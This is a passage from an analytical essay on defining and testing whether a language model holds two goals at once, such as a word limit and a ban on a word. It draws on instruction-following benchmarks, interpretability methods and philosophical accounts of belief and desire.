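| Ban alone | 25% | 2% | 73% |
| Both | 72% | 1% | 27% |

The limit raises the probability of stopping by 50 points without the ban and by 47 points with it. The ban lowers the probability of "Paris" by 28 points without the limit but by only 9 points with it, mostly because the limit leaves less probability for any further word. When the answer continues, the ban affects the choice of word nearly as much with the limit as without it, cutting the share of "Paris" from 33% to 4% with the limit and from 38% to 3% without it.

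In this example, each goal influences the same token while the other is present. Many tokens would show an effect of only one goal, or of neither, so the experimenter should report how many positions show both. The interchange interventions that swap the limit and leave the ban in place apply the same test to the model's internal states. Steering with two vectors can't replace this test, because the experimenter supplies both goals.

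### Up to twelve constraints

Mariya Vasileva's *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* reports a large experiment on whether models can satisfy several constraints together. Each prompt in its benchmark, the Constraint Saturation Evaluation, contains 1 to 12 constraints drawn from 36 types. A prompt might ask for a short essay on renewable energy in exactly three paragraphs, without the letter "e", using words of at most eight letters and including "solar", "carbon" and "wind". One program checks whether the response meets each constraint, and another rejects combinations it can identify as impossible.

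The results cover 15 models and 369,753 checks. These are averages over the models.

| Constraints in the prompt | Passed individually | Answers that passed all |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.7% | 70.7% |
| 8 | 40.7% | 5.7% |
| 12 | 29.2% | 1.4% |

GPT-5.5 did best. It met 98.4% of constraints when given one at a time and 80.2% when given eight at once. Seven was the smallest number of constraints at which fewer than half of its answers met all of them. For 12 of the 15 models, that number was three or fewer.

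Vasileva concludes that failures on different constraints are nearly independent. Across 601 pairs of constraint types, the mean correlation between failures was only +0.067. Correlations were highest between constraints that depend on the same feature of the text. For example, the correlation was 0.50 between a constraint that sets the number of sentences and one that requires the sentences' first letters to spell a word. An answer with the wrong number of sentences fails both.

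At first sight, the constraints in the table don't seem to pass or fail independently. If each had an independent 41% chance of passing, all eight would pass in 0.41⁸ = 0.08% of answers, but the actual rate is about 70 times higher.

This is partly because 41% is an average over very different models. With eight constraints, the models' pass rates on individual constraints ranged from 12.1% to 80.2%. Raising each model's rate to the eighth power and averaging the results gives about 1.5%, and GPT-5.5 accounts for three quarters of that figure.

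The constraints also differ in difficulty. In prompts with eight or more constraints, models avoided a forbidden word 87.4% of the time but produced an exact number of characters only 4.5% of the time. Some prompts therefore contain mostly easy constraints, and these supply many of the joint successes. If half the prompts have two constraints that each pass 90% of the time, and the other half have two that each pass 30% of the time, the average pass rate is 60%. Squaring that average gives a joint rate of 36%, but the actual joint rate is (81% + 9%) / 2 = 45%. Differences in difficulty raise the joint rate in this way only when they are between prompts. Combining an easy and a hard constraint in the same prompt lowers it, since pass rates of 100% and 20% also average 60% but give a joint rate of 20%.

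Vasileva had three models answer each prompt five times and counted a success if any answer passed every check. The largest gain was 22 to 24 points, whereas independent attempts should have produced a gain of 51 to 54. The models tended to fail on the same prompts each time, which confirms that prompts differ in difficulty.

Even a small correlation adds up over eight constraints. In the beta-binomial, a standard statistical model, a correlation of 0.067 between every pair raises the 0.08% to 0.5%. Some failures also affected many constraints at once. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 Pro refused to answer in about half the cases where they failed a possible prompt. Gemini 3.1 Pro often left out the markers meant to enclose its answer, so the verifiers checked its reasoning as well. The published correlations are medians across models for each pair, so they barely reflect problems confined to a few models.

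Vasileva also compares the joint success rate with a prediction based on each constraint's pass rate. The actual rate is 1 point higher than predicted with twelve constraints, but 26 points higher with only one. A single constraint can't interact with others, so the 26-point gap must come from an error in the prediction. The prediction appears to use pass rates averaged over prompts with any number of constraints, which are too low for prompts with few. Vasileva attributes the excess to base rates, not to anything special the models do.

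### What the weak correlations imply

The weak correlations are evidence against the idea that a model can satisfy only a fixed number of constraints and drops the rest. If a model always satisfied exactly four of eight constraints, chosen at random, satisfying one would make the others less likely to be satisfied, and the correlation between any two would be −1/7, or about −0.14. Only one of the 601 pairs had a correlation below −0.05. However, some prompts are harder than others, which raises the correlations and could hide a modest trade-off.

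Adding constraints makes each one less likely to pass, which is interference in the factorial sense. The pass rate for individual constraints fell from 70.7% to 40.7% as the number of constraints rose from one to eight, and the constraints in the larger prompts weren't harder on average when tested singly. Vasileva argues that joint success collapses because failures accumulate, without any interference between constraints, but accumulation alone would leave each constraint's own pass rate unchanged. The correlations show only that, within an answer, failing one constraint is a weak predictor of failing another.

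Constraints on the structure of the text, such as its number of sentences, lost their initial pass rate about twice as fast as constraints on particular words and letters. Vasileva's explanation is that a model has to keep track of some constraints throughout the answer but only has to satisfy others once. To measure this, the verifiers also give a partial score. For example, an answer with 48 words instead of 50 fails but scores 0.96. The gap between the average partial score and the pass rate was 50 points for the rule that no word may appear twice, and 2 points for including required words. Across the 36 constraint types, pass rates tended to fall faster when this gap was larger (the rank correlation between gap and slope was −0.58).

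The paper interprets a large gap as a sign that the model understood the constraint but couldn't maintain it. A high partial score is weak evidence of that, because it may be easy to get by accident. Ordinary prose contains many words that appear only once and may contain a given letter only a few times, so a model that ignored these rules might still score well. Avoiding a letter is also an exception to the pattern. Its gap was 49 points, but its pass rate in prompts with eight or more constraints was still 95% of its pass rate alone. Of the violations of this rule, 70.6% came in the first fifth of the answer, which doesn't look like a gradual loss of attention.

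The benchmark has no runs in which a constraint is missing but its verifier still applies, so its pass rates don't measure influence.

More reliable handling of each constraint would help a great deal. A model that met each of eight constraints 98% of the time, independently of the others, would meet all eight in 85% of its answers. Telling models to plan before writing didn't consistently increase the number of constraints they could handle. Asking them to check and revise their answers helped two of the three models tested, but they handled at most one or two more constraints.

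### Interference without conflict

A constraint can interfere with a task even when the two are compatible. Qi, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *On the Paradoxical Interference between Instruction-Following and Task Solving*, took problems that a model had already solved and derived five constraints from its correct answer, on length, keywords, method, style and structure. They added these constraints to the prompt. The model could have met all of them by repeating its earlier answer.

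Many models failed instead. Claude Sonnet 4.5 still solved 91.4% of the problems and GLM-Z1-32B solved 64.9%, averaged over mathematics, coding and questions that require combining several facts. On coding problems, GPT-4.1 mini solved only 50.8%, even though it followed 90.9% of the instructions in the IFEval benchmark.

The researchers compared two of the four conditions in a factorial design, the task alone and the task with the constraints. The two conditions without the task matter less here, because they give the model no problem to solve. But the comparison does need a control for the effect of changing the prompt at all. The model had only just managed to solve some of the selected problems, so any change to the prompt might make it fail.

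Qi and colleagues ran such a control on the mathematics problems by rewording the original prompt to make it as long as the constrained one. The six models in this test solved an average of 94.6% of the problems with the longer wording and 89.4% with the constraints. The researchers call the loss from the longer wording negligible, but it is about half the loss with the constraints. The constraints themselves therefore lowered these models' mathematics results by about 5 points, not by the 10.6 points in the main score. The losses were larger for coding and for questions that combine facts, but the researchers ran no such control for those.

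When the researchers required solutions to mathematics problems to include between 1 and 16 keywords, models included more than 94% of the keywords on average but solved only 84% of the problems. Most of the drop in accuracy came with the first five keywords. Someone who checked only for the keywords would have missed this drop. An experimenter testing the ban on "Paris" should likewise check whether the answer still describes the right city.

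The researchers also inspected 50 failures. In some, the model reasoned incorrectly. In others, it found the right solution but broke an output requirement, for example by leaving out the units. The outputs in the second group failed the verifier, but the model was evidently still working on the problem.

Models attended more to the constraints when generating failed answers than successful ones, especially towards the end. This could mean that attention to the constraints interfered with solving the problem, or that models attend more to their instructions when they are having difficulty. Kang and Kim's test of PASTA gives some support to the first explanation, because models solved fewer problems when their attention was forced onto a formatting instruction. However, forcing attention is a much cruder change than adding a constraint to the prompt.

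### Goals that cannot both succeed

When two goals contradict each other, an answer can't satisfy both, but both may still influence it. He, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied this in *ConInstruct* by adding conflicting constraints to 100 detailed instructions. One prompt asked for an email of exactly five sentences and later for at least ten.

When asked directly whether an instruction contained a conflict, the better models usually answered correctly. Claude Sonnet 4.5 achieved an F1 score of 87.3%, a measure that penalizes both missed conflicts and false alarms. Answering "yes" every time would score about 67%. But when asked only to carry out the instruction, models often didn't mention the conflict. GPT-4o didn't mention it in 97.5% of cases with one or two conflicts. Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned it in 45%, asking the user to clarify in 36% and choosing a resolution itself in 9%.

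If a model can identify a conflict between two constraints when asked, it has access to both, but they may not both be active while it writes. A model that doesn't mention a conflict may still have noticed it. When He and colleagues told GPT-4o to look for conflicts and ask about them, it did so in 96% of the cases that contained a conflict, but it also asked for clarification in 40% of the cases that contained none.

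The researchers checked which constraint the answer satisfied in three types of conflict. Adding a conflicting constraint made the answer less likely to satisfy the original one, and a constraint was more likely to be satisfied if it came later in the prompt. GPT-4o judged the answers, and its verdicts matched human labels in 90% of a sample of 100. These pass-or-fail verdicts can't show whether the model treats the later instruction as a correction and drops the earlier one, or acts on both and gives the later one more weight.

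Vasileva's benchmark also includes 444 prompts whose constraints can't all be met. Some required an answer that avoided the letter "e" but included a word such as "telephone". Models included the word in 73% of cases and never avoided the letter. Other prompts required certain numbers but no digits. Models left out the digits in 91% of cases and never supplied the numbers as required.

Vasileva interprets these results as evidence that models prioritize including a specific word over avoiding a letter, and obeying a prohibition over meeting a requirement. A simpler explanation is that some constraints are easier to satisfy by accident. For example, an ordinary essay uses the letter "e" many times but may well contain no digits. The experiment can't show which constraint the model was trying harder to meet without runs that leave out each constraint.

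Conflicting goals are more informative when each can be partly met. Suppose a model writes about 26 words when told to use at most 30, about 75 when told to use at least 60, and about 100 with no limit. Given both instructions, it averages about 50 words per answer. If half the answers have about 26 words and half about 75, the model is following one limit in each answer. If nearly all have between 45 and 55, neither limit alone explains their length, and both are probably influencing each answer even though it satisfies neither.

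## Which criterion an account of jointly held goals needs

The factorial design shows how the limit and the ban each affect the output when the other is present. It does not by itself show whether the model holds both goals, because the four criteria can lead to different answers about the same runs. One way to choose between the criteria is to list what an account of jointly held goals has to do and check each criterion against that list.

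### Six demands on the account

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) took this approach to belief in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, proposing that a belief-like representation in a language model has to meet four conditions: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use by the model. The use condition also applies to goals, but the accuracy condition doesn't. Unlike a belief, a goal isn't wrong when the world doesn't match it, and that is when it is most needed.

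An account of jointly held goals should meet these demands:

1. Accident. It must separate a goal that the model holds from one that the output merely satisfies.
2. Failure. It must allow a model to hold the ban and still write "Paris".
3. Number. It must tell two goals from one combined goal.
4. Time. It must say over which tokens the model holds each goal, since joint holding requires an overlap.
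5. Selectivity. It must not be true of every network.
6. Testability. An experimenter must be able to run a test that could prove the claim wrong.

The requirement about failure fits a principle Chalmers describes, that a system desires something, roughly, when it acts in a way that would bring that thing about if its beliefs were true. So a model that exceeds the limit only because it miscounted can still have the goal of staying within it.

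The table scores the four criteria on the assumption that the experimenter measures influence against a matched contrast condition and judges robustness by influence, not by pass rates.

| Demand | Influence | Lasting representation | Causal match | Robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Accident** | Yes | Yes, if removing the trace changes the output | Yes, with a suitable baseline | Yes |
| **Failure** | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
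| **Number** | Partly | Partly | Yes, if the variables can change separately | Partly |
| **Time** | Only where the goal has an effect | Yes, but it misses re-read goals | Yes, with swaps at each position | No |
| **Selectivity** | Yes | Only with the removal test | Only with a restricted alignment map | Yes, but blind habits pass |
| **Testability** | Yes | Partly, because a second copy can hide the use | Partly, because free text is hard to predict | Yes, for a stated perturbation set |

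None of the criteria meets every demand. Influence is the easiest to test, but it can't show how many goals there are. The limit and the ban could each change the output even if the model has merged them into one aim. Probes have a similar problem, since two directions in the activations might both be inputs to a single rule. Only a causal model makes explicit whether the goals are separate variables.

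### Why passing one test doesn't guarantee passing another

The criteria would be easier to choose between if one of them implied the rest. Five cases show that none does.

A goal can influence the output without the model pursuing it. For example, a small model might ignore bans in English and be unable to read Welsh. If someone tells it in Welsh not to say "Paris", it replies that it doesn't understand, and "Paris" disappears from its answers. The ban then has a large influence in the intended direction. Checking the sign of the influence excludes priming, where naming a word makes it more likely, but not this case.

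A model can also contain information that it doesn't use. Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, illustrate this with Othello-GPT, a network trained on move sequences from the board game Othello. Probes could read the state of each square from the network's activations with an error rate of 1.7%. Goldstein and Levinstein imagine that the network represents only the moves, and that the probe has learned the rules and uses them to compute the board. The probe would be just as accurate, even though the network didn't represent the board. Editing the activations is the way to rule this out, and in the real network such edits changed the moves as expected.

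The removal test excludes information that the model doesn't use, but a model may use information for another purpose, as Claude did with its representation of "Spanish". A model could keep a trace of the ban on "Paris" throughout a description and use it only if someone asked which word was forbidden. Requiring "Paris" to return when the experimenter removes the trace would exclude this case, but it would also make influence on the description part of the definition of representation.

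An untrained network can match a causal model if the alignment map is flexible enough, as the triviality result showed. But the network's random weights don't make its output follow an instruction.

A trained habit can be robust even if the model doesn't represent any rule. For example, training may have only lowered the score of the token "Paris".

Finally, a goal can be real but fragile. A model may represent and obey the ban under one wording, with every swap working as predicted, but ignore it under another. Chalmers describes similar fragility in edited facts. After researchers edited a model to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, it still didn't name the Eiffel Tower when given the opening "Rome has a tower called".

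| Case | Influence | Representation | Causal match | Robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Ban the model can't read** | Passes | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| **Ban the model uses only to answer questions** | Fails | Passes | Fails | Fails |
| **Untrained network with a flexible map** | Fails | Fails | Passes | Fails |
| **Trained habit, compared with an untrained copy** | Passes | Fails | Fails | Passes |
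| **Ban obeyed under one wording** | Passes | Passes | Passes | Fails |

There is one partial exception. A goal that is robust in the worst case must influence the output under the unchanged prompt if the perturbation set includes that prompt. Robustness on average doesn't guarantee this. For example, a rule to call Paris "the City of Light" might hide the ban's effect under the original prompt, even if the ban has a strong effect in all the versions that leave out the nickname.

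### Representations, behaviour or both

Philosophers who ask whether language models have desires disagree about which of these kinds of evidence matters. Goldstein and Levinstein ask whether a model has internal representations and whether it has robust dispositions to act. In 2024 they wrote that a model with both would have beliefs, desires and intentions. The introduction to the 2026 version omits that sentence but keeps the two questions. Their position favours the representation and robustness criteria together.

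Goldstein and Levinstein find strong evidence that models have internal representations, but they leave open whether models have robust dispositions. In the later version, they give the example of coding agents, which divide an objective into subgoals, run tests and revise their plans when something fails. But users set the agents' goals, and several sources, including early training, later training and the prompt, shape the agents' behaviour at once. An agent's apparent goals might then be a mix of competing dispositions with no clear order of priority.

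They think instability is potentially the most serious problem. If a small change in a question makes a model behave very differently, it is hard to see the model as pursuing one goal by various means. They suggest two possible replies. Each session might create a separate agent with its own desires, or behaviour that varies across sessions might come from one stable goal, such as pleasing the user.

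These replies lead to different counts in the running case. Goldstein and Levinstein don't say how to count goals, but their conditions suggest that two goals would be two representations, each with its own stable effect on behaviour. The limit and the ban might qualify as two goals within one session. But if the underlying goal is to please the user, they are two means to a single end. Both descriptions can be true, just as someone can aim to buy flour and to heat an oven in order to bake one cake. An account of joint holding should therefore test whether the model holds the two goals that the experimenter has specified with verifiers, rather than try to count all of the model's goals.

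Chalmers is more interested in the mechanism. He proposes *thought logging*, a system that would use computational facts about a model to list its beliefs, goals and other attitudes over time. One entry might be "Goal: I win this game of chess". In the running example, the log might contain one entry for the limit and another for the ban.

Such a log needs more than a list of active concepts because, as Chalmers points out, "kill" and "humans" could both be active whether a system represents "Kill humans" or "Don't kill humans". The log also has to identify the attitude, since a system can represent an outcome as a goal, a belief or a mere supposition. Probes have mostly detected belief-like states, which researchers can check against the facts, and it isn't obvious how to extend probes to goals. Experimenters know which runs had a ban in the prompt, but they have no such label for a goal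 that came from training.

Many theories that Chalmers reviews explain what a state represents by the information it carries, by how the system uses it, or both. Applied to goals, these theories favour lasting representations that pass the removal test, and causal models that show how a network uses them. A log could record a word limit and a ban on "Paris" in separate entries, which would count as two goals, or in a single entry for "at most 30 words and no 'Paris'". The format doesn't show which is correct. To choose between them, the experimenter needs to know whether the network can change one condition without the other.

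*Interpretationists* hold that the best explanation of a system's behaviour determines what it believes and wants. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, describe this as an "if and only if" claim. On this view, a system has beliefs and desires exactly when they explain its behaviour well, and no particular internal state has to correspond to them. This supports using influence and robustness as criteria, as does the argument that behaviour should come first when people attribute mental states to models.

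The best explanation has to be simple and accurate about what would happen in other circumstances. Lederman and Mahowald contrast a falling apple with a person buying coffee. Gravity explains the apple's fall, so adding a desire to reach the ground explains nothing more. A desire for coffee explains the person's behavior far more simply than a complete physical account would, and it also helps predict what they would do if the nearest café were closed.

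Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman defend *objective interpretationism*. In a comment on the blog pauldfr, Goldstein compares desires to tectonic plates, which exist if and only if they are part of the best theory of geology. On his view, desires are likewise real if they are part of the best theory of behaviour, even without structured internal representations. He treats each conversation as its own agent, so a ban that applies in only one conversation can be a genuine goal there.

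*On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* (Congdon, 2025) quotes Chalmers's remark that language models plausibly have beliefs and desires if interpretationism is correct. DeVita considers this a weakness of the view, arguing in *How Should We Interpret Large Language Models?* that it attributes mental states to artificial systems too freely. Requiring a *best* explanation answers part of the objection, because it excludes the apple and would exclude an untrained network, whose output no goal helps to predict. But it still allows goals in systems with very simple workings. The objection is therefore stronger against claims about minds than against the narrower claim that a ban is active while a model produces a description.

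### Two goals or one combined goal

If an agent's goals are whichever ones best explain its behaviour, one goal may always seem to be enough. Wilder, in *do llms have beliefs*, cites the statistician Leonard Savage's theorem that an agent with sufficiently coherent preferences must act as if it were maximising the average of some utility function. We can therefore describe any such agent as having the single goal of maximising that average. The theorem doesn't show that the agent has only one goal in a more useful sense, because the function may have parts that vary independently.

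Let L be 1 if the answer keeps to the word limit and 0 otherwise, and let B be the same for the ban. Two simple utility functions are

separate: U = L + B,

fused: U = L × B.

The separate and fused functions are both highest when an answer meets both constraints, so a model that follows one may write the same successful descriptions as a model that follows the other. The functions differ once one constraint has failed. Suppose the experimenter supplies an opening of 31 words that doesn't mention "Paris", so that L is 0 whatever the model writes. Avoiding "Paris" still raises U from 0 to 1 under the separate function, but U stays at 0 under the fused function, so a model that follows the fused function has no reason to avoid the word.

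This gives a behavioural test. Suppose 60% of continuations avoid "Paris" without the ban, and 95% avoid it with the ban after a 12-word opening. If the figure is still 95% after the 31-word opening, the ban works independently of the limit. If it falls to 60%, the two constraints look like parts of one goal. The experimenter should also run the reverse test, with an opening that already contains "Paris", to see whether the model still keeps its continuation brief.

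A fall to 60% could also mean that any broken rule leads the model to continue as if its instructions didn't apply. Openings that break an unrelated rule, such as a request for plain text, can serve as a control. If they weaken the ban just as much, the fall isn't evidence that the model has fused the ban with the limit.

Interpretationists can use this test without looking inside the network. They would count two goals if the separate function predicts the model's behaviour better in such cases, and one if the fused function does.

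### Two candidate definitions

The following definitions combine the tests into formal accounts. They are constructions, not established results, and no experiment has validated them.

Both use goals 1 to k with verifiers V₁ to Vₖ, a perturbation set, and a threshold θ that the experimenter fixes in advance. Under the *behavioural definition*, a model jointly holds the goals over a stretch of text if it meets two conditions:

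1. Each goal has a positive signed influence when all the others are present. For every goal i and every perturbation p in the set,

   E[Vᵢ with all goals, under p] − E[Vᵢ with all goals except i, under p] ≥ θ.

2. The influences occur within single outputs. The answers to the full prompt must not be explicable as a mixture of answers in which the model ignored at least one goal.

To test a claim about part of an answer, the experimenter gives the model the same partial answers in every condition and applies the verifiers to the model's continuations.

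If the goals conflict, the verifiers should give graded scores rather than pass or fail. In the earlier example, a model told to write at most 30 words and at least 60 averaged about 50. With pass-or-fail verifiers, the measured influence of each limit could be close to zero, because the answers fail both tests. If we measure length in words, adding the upper limit lowers the average from 75 to 50, and adding the lower limit raises it from 26 to 50, so the model can count as holding both goals even though its answers meet neither.

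The *mechanistic definition* keeps these conditions and adds two more:

3. Each goal has its own internal variable. An experimenter can find it with a linear alignment map fitted on other prompts, and changing it alone has the same effect on the output as changing that goal alone in the prompt.
4. The variables for all the goals are active over the same interval, meaning that a change to any of them at those tokens has its predicted effect.

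Changing one variable may still affect how often the model meets the other goal. In the factorial example, deleting the ban from the full prompt also made answers keep to the word limit more often. A successful change to the ban's internal variable should have the same effect. A criterion that required answer lengths to stay unchanged would reject a variable that works correctly.

### Applying the definitions

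The definitions agree about some cases and not about others.

| Case | Behavioural definition | Mechanistic definition |
|---|---|---|
| **Limit and ban in the factorial example** | Jointly held, if the influence survives the perturbations | Jointly held where both variables can be changed separately |
| **One goal per answer, chosen at random** | Not jointly held | Not jointly held |
| **One fused goal** | Jointly held, unless the perturbations include an answer that has already broken one constraint | Not two goals |
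| **Ban re-read only when needed** | Jointly held | Jointly held only where the model re-reads the ban |

In the factorial example, each goal's influence exceeds the threshold of 0.20 when the other is present, and no mixture of answers to the incomplete prompts could match the pass rates under the full prompt. Whether the model counts as holding both goals under the behavioural criterion then depends on the perturbation set. If the set includes an opening such as "The capital of France is", the ban's influence could fall below the threshold, and the model would no longer count as holding both over that set.

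To reach the mechanistic verdict, the experimenter would change the ban's variable in runs with the full prompt. If the network then behaves as it does under the limit alone, about 90% of answers should meet the limit and 40% should avoid "Paris". The experimenter would then change the limit's variable and compare the results with those under the ban alone. Both changes need to work at the same tokens, such as those at the end of a sentence, where the model could either stop or begin a new sentence with "Paris".

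The mixture condition is needed to rule out a model that chooses one goal at random for each answer. If half its answers follow only the limit and half only the ban, 47.5% meet the limit and 67.5% avoid "Paris". The influences are 0.475 − 0.05 = 0.425 for the limit and 0.675 − 0.40 = 0.275 for the ban. Both exceed 0.20, so the model passes the first condition even though it never pursues both goals in one answer. It fails the mixture condition because a mixture of single-goal answers explains its answers exactly.

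The mixture condition has little power when pass rates are low. If the full prompt produced rates of 45% and 65%, a blend of about 47% limit-only answers, 47% ban-only answers and 7% answers that follow neither would produce the same rates. To rule out such a blend, the experimenter would need more detailed evidence, such as the share of answers that pass both verifiers or the whole distribution of answer lengths.

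A model might also alternate between goals within an answer, following the ban in one sentence and the limit in the next. It could pass the behavioural definition over the whole answer but would fail if judged sentence by sentence from the same partial answers, because only one goal has an effect at a time. An experimenter who reports that a model holds goals jointly therefore has to state the length of text over which this was judged.

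The definitions differ more clearly on the fused goal. Each instruction changes the output when the other is present, and every answer responds to both, so there are two goals under the behavioural definition unless the perturbation set includes something like the 31-word opening. Under the mechanistic definition, the experimenter would look for a way to change the ban alone. If every edit that disables the ban also disables the limit, the ban would have no separate variable, and the results would resemble those for the prompt with neither goal, with 10% of answers within the limit and 30% without "Paris".

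If the model re-reads a ban on "Paris" only when that word becomes likely, the ban still meets the behavioural definition, because its effect is the same as if the model had carried it throughout. Under the mechanistic definition, the ban has a variable in the answer's activations only at those few tokens. If the limit's variable is also active at those tokens, the model jointly holds the ban and the limit there, but not over the whole description.

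An experimenter could loosen the mechanistic definition by letting the prompt's stored keys and values count as the variable. The model would then count as holding the ban throughout. But this would remove much of the difference between being ready to act on a goal and acting on it, and the loosened definition would add little to the behavioural one, which already covers edits to the prompt.

### What each definition gives up

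The behavioural definition doesn't identify the mechanism, so it can't distinguish a network that obeys the ban from one whose software blocks the word. It can count a fused goal as two if the perturbations are too mild. It also misses a goal when a second cause hides the goal's effect. The mechanistic definition shares this last fault because it also includes the influence condition.

The mechanistic definition can't be applied in every case. It requires access to the model's activations, and the necessary interventions are still difficult for long answers. Its linear maps may also miss a variable that the network stores in another form. Tsvetkov recounts an older version of this worry from around 1990, when some philosophers argued that beliefs and desires don't correspond neatly to the states of neural networks. Others, following Dennett, replied that attributing beliefs and desires to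 a network could still be useful. If the first group is right about a particular model, the limit and the ban could each reliably affect its answers without having separate variables.

Counting each separate variable as a goal can also give too high a count. In the price task, Alpaca came close to having one variable for the lower bound and another for the upper bound, but the task was only to say whether an amount fell within the range. A mechanistic test could count the two bounds as two goals, although most people would call them parts of one. The verifiers must decide in advance whether the goal is to satisfy each bound or to give the right answer. The count depends on that choice, as other measures of goals do.

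Goldstein and Levinstein expect questions about a model's desires to be easier to answer by looking at internal representations than by interpretationism, because researchers have complete access to a model's internals but only limited evidence about its behaviour. This advantage is smaller for jointly held goals. Researchers can't tell which alignment map is right just from having complete access to the activations, whereas the contrast between two prompts is simple to state and repeat.

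The best core for a formal account is therefore signed influence measured with the other goals present, together with a check that this influence occurs within single outputs. The claim should cover only the conditions under which the influence is robust. A causal match is necessary for claiming that the network keeps the goals separate. A lasting representation can support that claim, but requiring one would exclude a model that obeys both constraints by looking them up whenever they matter.
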